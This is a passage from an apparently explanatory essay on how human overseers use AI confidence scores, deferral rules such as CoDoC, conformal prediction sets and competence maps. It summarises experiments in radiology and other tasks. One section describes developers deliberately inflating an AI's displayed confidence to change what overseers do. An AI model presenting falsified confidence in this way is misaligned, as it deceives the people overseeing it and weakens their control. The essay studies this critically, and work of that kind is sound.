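| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Five confident errors, then normal | Every round | Bets stayed low |
| Li and Steyvers | Constant shift or reversal | Every round | Most people learned to correct for a shift |

Feedback alone does not explain the difference, since participants in the betting game also received it. But their AI changed twice without notice, whereas the AI in Li and Steyvers's study followed one rule throughout. The overconfident and underconfident scores in *Learning to Trust* also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so participants only had to move their cut-off. On the logic puzzles, treating high confidence as right and low confidence as wrong would have been correct on 8 of 15 puzzles, so feedback could not have taught people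 to gain much from those labels.

Real overseers seldom get such prompt or complete feedback. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for months, or ever. A loan officer finds out whether accepted applicants repay, but never whether rejected ones would have. Even with feedback, an overseer cannot detect a small error in the scores from a handful of results, as the earlier example of ten answers at 90% showed.

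Li and Steyvers suggest that designers might be able to tolerate more miscalibration if people can correct the scores themselves. This is a weak reason to leave scores uncorrected, because if an organisation has enough outcome data to teach its overseers to correct the scores, its developers can use the same data to fix them for everyone, for example by temperature scaling.

### Changing the scores on purpose

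Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, made roughly calibrated scores less accurate on purpose, and people's decisions improved. Their participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes, choosing between two answers each time. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. (The "AI" was actually the average answer of earlier participants.)

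People moved their marker only about half the time, so much of the good advice had no effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would move it and how far. They then searched for the change to the AI's confidence scores that the model predicted would produce the best final answers. The change they found exaggerated the AI's confidence, especially when it was low, but left its choice of answer unchanged. One setting of their formula would raise a confidence just above 50% to at least 73%.

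In new experiments with American participants, the exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. British participants did only two tasks, and their accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. But the AI was right on 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, so, as with the fake hotel reviews, people could improve just by following it more often. In the model's simulations, the benefit shrank from 3.1 points when the AI was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

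The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues also gave no feedback on individual answers, so participants could not learn that the scores were too high. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results because that experiment did not study how people react over time.

Understating an AI's confidence may help when the AI is used for teaching. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. During practice, one group saw confidence scores that were too cautious for the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated scores, and a third saw only the AI's answers. Only the group that saw the cautious scores became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error fell by 0.046.

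Novices started out overconfident, and a very accurate AI has to give scores close to 0% or 100% to be calibrated, which does nothing to reduce their overconfidence. Participants who saw the cautious scores became more cautious in general, but no better than the other groups at telling which cells were cancerous. This fits the finding in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. A hospital that exaggerated its AI's confidence to improve today's diagnoses might therefore also make its trainees more overconfident.

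### Calibrated scores that are hard to use

Even perfectly calibrated scores can lead a rational person to the wrong decision. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves this for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the AI's goes up, and shows that for some sets of cases, every decision rule that meets this condition is worse than the best possible rule.

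In a small example, a doctor forms an opinion about each of 200 patients and then sees the AI's confidence that the patient is ill.

| AI's confidence | Doctor's first opinion | Patients | Actually ill | Confidence after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Probably healthy | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 60% | Probably healthy | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 60% | Probably ill | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 patients it gives a 60% chance of being ill are ill, as are 10 of the 100 it gives a 10% chance. The doctor's opinion is also informative on average, because 40% of the patients she thinks are ill really are, compared with 33% of those she thinks are healthy. But among the patients at 60%, those she thinks are ill are less likely to be ill than those she thinks are healthy, perhaps because harmless scars alarm her and the more dangerous signs do not.

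If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to treat only the patients in the second row, which leads to 40 mistakes. Among patients with the same AI score, the doctor would have to treat the ones she thinks are healthy and send home the ones she thinks are ill. Nobody would try such a rule without strong evidence. The best sensible rule is to treat everyone at 60%, which leads to 50 mistakes.

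Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore add a condition called *human alignment*. If the doctor and the AI are both at least as confident of illness in one group of patients as in another, the share who are ill must be at least as high in the first group as in the other. The second and third rows of the example violate this condition. When it holds, some sensible rule is the best rule, and when it nearly holds, some sensible rule is nearly the best.

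Developers can meet the condition by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, this replaces the score of 60% with 80% for patients she thinks are healthy and 40% for those she thinks are ill. She can now treat everyone above 50% and make only 40 mistakes. The method requires her to record her opinion before she sees the score, and developers need enough past cases at each level of her confidence to calculate the new scores.

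Evidence that this helps in practice is still modest. In existing data from the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where alignment was best. This comparison is between different tasks, so some other feature of the city task may explain the result.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, with help from a perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When people first guessed the less likely colour, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the more likely colour at a rate at least 0.15 higher. But those groups also saw different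 cards. In a cleaner comparison, where the cards were drawn in the same way and only the AI's scores changed, realignment raised the rate by 0.02.

### Whether tuning the scores is manipulation

Realigned scores depend on who sees them, but they are still honest. When the doctor in the example sees 80%, 80% of such patients are ill. With exaggerated scores, the developer knowingly displays a false number to change what the overseer does. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead its users and do not propose the method for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues warn that the method could be harmful when the stakes are high, since people may follow confident errors without noticing them.

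A company that sells an AI system also has its own reasons to want people to follow the system's advice, and an overseer could be held responsible for a decision based on an inflated confidence score. Telling the overseer about the exaggeration would remove the deception but probably much of the benefit too. In the city experiment, people who learned that their AI was overconfident rejected more of its right answers, and Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount inflated scores without any warning. The benefit of exaggeration therefore depends on overseers not knowing about it and seldom finding out which answers were right.

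*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes keeping the system's calibrated confidence separate from any version altered for teaching. The calibrated number would always be available, and the altered one would be labelled as such and used only for teaching.

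## Radiologists given AI probabilities, and systems that defer or offer a set of answers

Even when the AI's probability is accurate, the overseer has to combine it with her own opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they used a slider to show how likely it was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

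All participants saw the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it based its probabilities only on the image. Before starting, participants read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

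Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

On these findings the AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' own reached 0.88, so using both could help. Seeing the AI's probabilities cut the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not bring their estimates closer to the panel's on average. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI lacked, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's.

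The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's probabilities helped when they were close to zero and hurt when they were in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that a finding was absent. A radiologist who used the probabilities correctly would not do worse on average in any of these groups, since she could always ignore them. The radiologists must therefore have made mistakes in combining the AI's assessments with their own.

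### Combining two probabilities

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on 200 of the X-rays, and 80 of those patients are ill, so when she sees a shadow she correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%. The AI gives each patient a probability of 90%, 30% or 3%. It gives 3% to all 800 patients without a shadow, 20 of whom are ill. The table shows the 200 patients with a shadow, and what the radiologist would conclude if she combined the AI's probability with her own reading of the X-ray correctly or made various mistakes.

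| AI's probability | Patients (ill) | Correct answer | Treats the AI as independent | Gives the AI too little weight | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 (45) | 90% | 98% | 57% | 69% |
| 30% | 100 (30) | 30% | 72% | 37% | 50% |
| 3% | 50 (5) | 10% | 15% | 29% | 33% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the radiologist's odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the AI gives this probability to ill patients than to healthy ones. Her 40% estimate gives odds of 80 to 120, or 0.67. Among patients with a shadow, the AI gives a probability of 30% to 30 of the 80 who are ill (37.5%) and 70 of the 120 who are healthy (58.3%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.64, and the new odds are 0.67 × 0.64 = 0.43, so her estimate should fall from 40% to 30%.

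If she treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own, she calculates the ratio from all 1,000 patients instead. The AI gives 30% to 30 of the 100 ill patients and 70 of the 900 healthy ones, a ratio of 3.9. Her odds rise to 2.6, a probability of 72%. She has counted the shadow twice, because it led to her own 40% and also raised the AI's figure above the base rate of 10%.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for both mistakes with a model of how radiologists update:

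log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(r / (1 − r))

Here r is the radiologist's probability without the AI and p is her probability with it. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and works out the likelihood ratio among cases that look the same to her. In the version that best fitted the data, radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The last column of the table uses those weights, and the column before it uses the correct likelihood ratio with b = 0.26 and d = 1.

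Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but does no harm by itself. In the table, a radiologist who makes only this mistake always moves from 40% towards the correct answer but stops short. If she makes both mistakes, the AI still helps at 90% and 3%, but at 30% she moves up from 40% to 50% when she should have gone down. In the experiment too, confident predictions helped and uncertain ones did harm. In 22.5% of the assessments that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would have moved in the wrong direction, and in those cases seeing the AI's probability did take radiologists further from the panel. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they chose among only three versions of the model.

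Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. In the middle row, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap would arrive at 72%, which is worse than the 50% she reaches by both underweighting the AI and ignoring the overlap. She cannot easily correct for the overlap herself, because she would need to know how the AI's outputs vary among patients who look alike to her. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of when ignoring shared evidence makes AI assistance harmful.

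### Later studies

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings, counting an answer as correct if the radiologist's and the panel's probabilities were on the same side of 50%. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. This would make sense if knowing their own error rate helps radiologists decide when to defer to the AI. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error, so it is only suggestive.

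In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had 1,501 online participants judge whether statements were true while seeing a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had simply followed the AI. They did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between.

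These participants gave the AI's probability roughly its proper weight but were far too sure of their own judgement. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added 0.1. They remained overconfident even though they learned the right answer after every statement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, the two groups would need different training to use the same display.

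Radiologists' use of AI can also change a lot over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. They may have learned that the program was good, or they may have stopped checking. Their agreement with the program does not show who was right. Patient mortality did not change, though the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period.

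### Letting a rule decide who answers

If people are bad at combining an AI's probability with their own judgment, a designer can instead use *deferral*, in which a rule sends each case either to the AI or to a person. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best division of cases for cloudy areas in the lungs, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely costly, the best division left about half the cases to the AI alone. Most of the others went to radiologists who did not see the AI's probability. Many more would have gone to radiologists working with the AI if radiologists had combined its probability with their own judgment correctly.

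Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested such divisions on new participants. In the table, "confident" means the AI's probability was close enough to 0% or 100% for the AI to do better alone.

| Who judged the statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who saw one of three levels instead | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% |
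| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability was clearly better than showing them nothing. But once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing its probability on the rest made no significant difference. A simple display with three levels did as well as exact figures.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so they recalculated how to divide the statements between people and the AI for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. It judged 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best rule would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case with the AI's probability in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

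### How CoDoC learns when to defer

The best-known medical deferral system is CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) present it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC works with any diagnostic AI that gives a confidence score and leaves that AI unchanged, which matters because regulators or manufacturers often do not let hospitals modify a diagnostic product.

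CoDoC learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. At each score, it compares how well the AI and the clinicians did. Suppose 100 past scans had scores around 0.4, and the AI was right on 60 of them and the clinicians on 75. CoDoC would send new scans with similar scores to a clinician. If the AI was right on 97 of 100 scans scored around 0.02 and the clinicians on 94, CoDoC would let the AI decide new scans with scores in that range. The developers also choose how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

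CoDoC defers to clinicians only where the record shows they have been more accurate than the AI, so low AI confidence alone does not trigger a deferral.

Raw counts are unreliable when disease is rare. One of the datasets used to fit the rule had only 26 cancers, and many different cut-offs would have fitted them equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts, so that cases with similar scores contribute to each estimate. Smoothing gave nearly the same results as a plain search for the best cut-offs with large datasets, but did better on new cases with the small one.

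Dvijotham and colleagues tested the system on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. The table covers all cancers found within 39 months, including some that nobody caught at the time.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | Human readings per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
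| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the full process | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Compared with the full English process, CoDoC cut the share of healthy women with false alarms from 3.9% to 3.1% and the number of readings by two-thirds. These figures imply about a fifth fewer false alarms, although the abstract gives 25%. The AI was less accurate at an American screening centre whose patients were not in its training data. With a deferral rule fitted to local cases, the system still caught 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the centre's own readers, without significantly more false alarms.

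Deferral did not always help. In chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial tuberculosis programs but did not improve on the two best ones. To test whether a better deferral rule could improve on those two, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases, which would normally invalidate the result. Even then, it gained almost nothing. A hospital can discover from its records, before it installs anything, that its clinicians have little to add at any score, as was the case here.

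### What deferral costs in human control

All these results come from replaying old cases. No clinician worked with CoDoC during the tests, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical. Clinicians who know that a rule has already removed the easy scans might become more suspicious of the rest, or might tire sooner. Either would change the human accuracy that the rule depends on.

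Deferral also means that nobody oversees the individual cases the AI decides. About 85% of the mammograms would have no human reader in the version that defers to a single reader, and roughly two-thirds would have none in the version that defers to the full process. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers should be able to disregard or override a high-risk system's output, but they can't do that for scans they never see. People can still control the deferral rule by choosing how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms and setting the range of scores in which the AI may decide, and they can check a sample of its decisions.

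They would also need that sample because CoDoC's rule depends on comparing clinicians with the AI at every score. Once clinicians stop reading the scans with confident scores, the hospital stops collecting the data for that comparison. If the AI then began to make confident mistakes, for example after a change of scanner, the rule would keep sending it the same cases.

A clinician may also notice things the AI was not designed to detect. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that a radiologist reading a chest X-ray for tuberculosis may find another disease, which a tuberculosis program would miss. Their accuracy figures do not include these missed findings.

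### Prediction sets

A *prediction set* keeps a person involved in every case but replaces the probability with a short list of possible answers. Developers usually build one with *conformal prediction*, which *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes as a wrapper around an existing model. The developer chooses a coverage rate, such as 90%, and the lists contain the right answer at that rate.

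Suppose a model chooses among four diagnoses, and the developer has held back 99 past cases from its training. She scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A probability of 70% gives a score of 0.30, and lower probabilities give higher scores. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.85, as her cut-off. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

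| | Pneumonia | Fluid | Collapsed lung | Tumour | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 92% | 4% | 3% | 1% | Pneumonia |
| Patient B | 55% | 25% | 12% | 8% | Pneumonia, fluid |
| Patient C | 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% | All four |

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes her true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

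A higher coverage rate also lengthens the lists. For 95% coverage, the developer would use the 95th score. If that score were 0.92, the list would include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%, and patient B's list would grow from two diagnoses to four.

### What the 90% covers

The coverage rate is an average over patients, so it can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time. If the sets for the other 100 contain it only 45% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examined this problem with simulated decision-makers, including an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set. Changing how the method scores answers improved decisions on the worst-served classes and slightly worsened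 them on the best-served ones.

The 90% rate does not apply to each kind of set either. Patient C's set contains every option, so it must include the right answer. If a tenth of all sets are like hers, the rest include the right answer only about 89% of the time. An overseer who sees a single diagnosis labelled "90%" may reasonably read the label as a confidence score, but the method does not guarantee that single-diagnosis sets are right 90% of the time.

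The average also depends on which cases the developer happened to hold back. With only 99 of them, the true coverage could easily be three points above or below 90%. More importantly, the argument fails if new patients come from a different source. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner and the model now gives the true diagnosis a probability below 15% for a quarter of patients, coverage drops to 75% while the screen still shows 90%.

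### People choosing from a list

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) tested people on three tasks with no help from a model, a fixed-length list of the model's top answers, or a conformal set, whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists. Both groups saw alternative answers, so the advantage probably came from the varying length, which shows people when the model is unsure. The sets did not always make people faster. No group saw a single answer with a confidence score, the display used in most of the earlier studies, so the experiment does not show whether a set is better.

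Zhang, Hullman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found more mixed results in a large online experiment. On easy images, people who saw conformal sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than those who saw the model's top answer or a fixed list of top answers. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. Overseers most need help with such images, but the coverage guarantee may not hold for them, so the sets may have been useful more as suggestions than for their guarantee.

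A set of answers leaves out each answer's probability, which a rational person would want to know. Hullman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best way to use a set is not well defined. Patient B's list would look the same if the model had given pneumonia 41% and fluid 40%. A doctor can use calibrated probabilities to weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm, as in the earlier example where she should act on anything above 1%. She can't do that calculation from a list alone, and the list leaves out a tumour to which the model gives 8%.

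One solution is to require people to choose from the list. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) summarises work by Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues that takes this approach. People no longer have to decide when to override the model, and designers can adjust the length of the lists so that people answer correctly as often as possible. But the requirement can also force an expert into error when the list omits the correct answer she would have chosen alone. Straitouri and colleagues call this *counterfactual harm*.

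Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 70 of 100 patients, and that sets with 90% coverage leave out the right answer for 10 of the 100. If she must choose from the set, she gets all 10 wrong, including, say, 6 she would have gotten right alone. To do better than she did alone, she has to be right about more than 70 of the remaining 90, where she was previously right about 64. Larger sets would leave out the right answer less often but also rule out fewer wrong ones. A lenient set lets her choose an answer outside it when she disagrees, but she then once again has to judge when the model is wrong.

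More recent work uses prediction sets to decide who should answer, which is closer to deferral. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the set for each image to choose which people in a group to consult. In simulations with labels that people had given earlier, this method classified images more accurately than simpler ways of choosing whom to consult. Those people had labelled the images without seeing any sets, so the result does not show how experts would behave if they had to choose from one.

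## Showing people where a model is competent

Deferral rules and prediction sets do part of the overseer's sorting. A competence map leaves every decision to her but shows her in advance which kinds of cases the system handles badly.

An overall success rate doesn't show where a model is competent. Suppose a system gets 78 of 80 routine cases right (97.5%) but only 12 of 20 unusual ones (60%), for an overall rate of 90%. An overseer who would get 75% of either type right by herself should accept every answer if she knows only the overall rate. If she knows both rates, she should take over the unusual cases, which raises the expected number of correct answers from 90 to 93. When researchers told soldiers how reliable their rifle aid was, they gave one figure for a whole session, so those experiments could not test the benefit of separate rates for different types of case.

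### Errors that people can learn to predict

Someone who works with a system for long enough may learn on her own which cases it gets right and which it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes this easier or harder. They call the line between the two kinds of cases the system's *error boundary*.

Participants in their online game inspected objects on an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only for types of object on which Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so participants could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

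For one participant, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After a costly mistake, the participant learned to override it on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. The participant lost money on another small red circle before working out that colour was irrelevant. Most of these mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

Participants earned more when one combination of features, such as red squares, accounted for all of Marvin's errors than when two did. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects in its weak area and never outside it, the share of participants choosing correctly rose as the game went on. When it erred on 85% of the objects in the weak area and 15% of the others, that share stayed close to half.

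The payoffs may partly explain that last result. If Marvin is right on 85% of ordinary objects, accepting its judgment earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so participants who never trusted it lost little. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

Berger and colleagues examined round-by-round data from three experiments and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

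People who know a system's weak spots can work around them as well as decide when to override the system. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers had sabotaged the AIs to fail in specific situations. For example, an AI might stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. A player who understood this could lure the enemy out of that quarter. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but less predictable one.

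### Accuracy on similar cases

Designers can show overseers how often the system was right on similar past cases, rather than leaving them to find its weak spots. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for doctors and call it a *localized reliability signal*. They base the recommendation on an experiment with 272 people. According to their summary, telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

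*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of a study in which members of the public judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. After each judgment, they learned whether they were right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
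| AI's answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The localized figures therefore helped, but ordinary confidence scores helped at least as much.

The claim about confident errors is misleading, because showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases at best did less damage than showing confidence scores when the AI was confidently wrong. The researchers chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that half came with low accuracy figures and half with misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who also saw the accuracy figure had 45% lower odds of following the wrong answer when the figure was low, and 88% higher odds when it was high. Confidence scores raised the odds more, to 2.8 times those of people who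 saw only the answer, but the difference between the two displays was not significant.

Localized accuracy figures may help overseers most when they conflict with the AI's confidence score. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers made sure that the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were either both above 80% or both below it for every case. In practice, the two will sometimes conflict. An AI might be 95% confident about a type of case on which it is right only 60% of the time, and an overseer would then have good reason to want the accuracy figure.

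### Warnings about known weaknesses

A guide to a model's competence can be as simple as a warning about one weakness. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people controlled a changing system with an AI's help. Participants who learned beforehand about a specific weakness of the AI outperformed those who had the same support without this information, particularly when the AI erred. After using the AI, they trusted it no less than the others did, so designers need not assume that disclosing a weakness will reduce trust.

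In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) instead showed warnings next to the cases they applied to. Their 225 online participants each classified 30 hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images or bird photographs. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two weak groups. For reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants had no AI, some saw its answers, and some also saw a warning on each item from a weak group, for example that the AI was 20% accurate on items of this type.

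People who saw the warnings were more accurate than people without AI, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and about 8 on birds. But they were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, so the evidence that the warnings themselves helped is limited. On satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate by themselves, neither the AI nor the warnings significantly changed overall accuracy.

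The warning helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart fairly well on their own but did worse after seeing the AI's wrong answers, and the warning largely prevented this decline.

For fake reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they covered. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so knowing that the AI was probably wrong did not seem to help them. With only two possible answers, an AI that is right 20% of the time can be useful, because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants apparently did not switch to the opposite answer, much as people who saw reversed confidence scores often ignored them instead of reversing them back. A warning such as "when the AI calls a review like this genuine, it is usually fake" might have worked better. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that warnings suggest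 how to correct the AI as well as when. They also recommend keeping warnings short and limiting them to common or serious failures, since people start to ignore constant alerts.

Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing a model's weakness, rather than telling people about it, can be difficult because a neural network has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining it to remove one fault can introduce others, and the extra training examples may be expensive or hard to find.

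### How to make a map and teach it

One precedent comes from automated vehicles, whose makers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as particular types of road, speeds and weather. A driver can check some of these conditions, such as rain, before switching the system on. But with a program that reads reviews or X-rays, people may not know in advance which conditions matter, so developers have to look for them in the program's results.

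In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated most of this work. In their main experiment, an AI helped people look for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars.

The first step is to group similar cases. A neural network converts each photograph into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A group contains all the cases within a certain distance of a central point. Behzad and colleagues instead grouped people with a *decision tree*, which sorts them by a series of questions about features such as age or working hours. They trained the tree to predict where the AI would err, but it was only 66% accurate.

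The developers then measure performance within each group on cases the AI was not trained on. Otherwise they would overestimate its accuracy. Behzad and colleagues' AI, for instance, was correct for 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of new people.

Accuracy figures for small groups of cases are unreliable, and searching through many groups for bad ones makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 50 groups of 40 cases and the AI is 90% accurate in all of them. About two groups will show an accuracy of 80% or less by chance, so developers should check any apparent weakness on new cases.

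Mozannar and colleagues also measured people's accuracy and how often they used the AI's answers, to find groups of cases where people's habits made them less accurate. Suppose that on 100 similar night-time photographs the AI is right on 90 and people alone are right on 60. If people use the AI's answer on 20 of them, chosen at random, they will get about 66 right. If they always used it, they would get 90 right, 24 more. If the AI is poor in some other group but people already ignore it there, a new rule would not improve their accuracy.

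A language model then describes each group in words after seeing examples from inside and outside it. The program searches for cases outside the group that resemble the description and cases inside it that don't, and the language model revises the description to account for them. In one example, the first version described highways at night in various weather. It didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the picture captions recorded cars only when there were some. After comparing the group with a busy city street, the model described the highways as uncongested.

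In the group's earlier research, participants had to work out such descriptions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those who did made significantly better decisions.

Finally, people learn the map through short lessons, a process called *onboarding*. For each group, a participant judges an example with the AI's answer available and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the group's description, the recommended action, and how accurate people and the AI are, and can browse more examples. Afterwards she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

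Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on the traffic-light task and on multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5. When a case fell within one of the groups, some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI's answer.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
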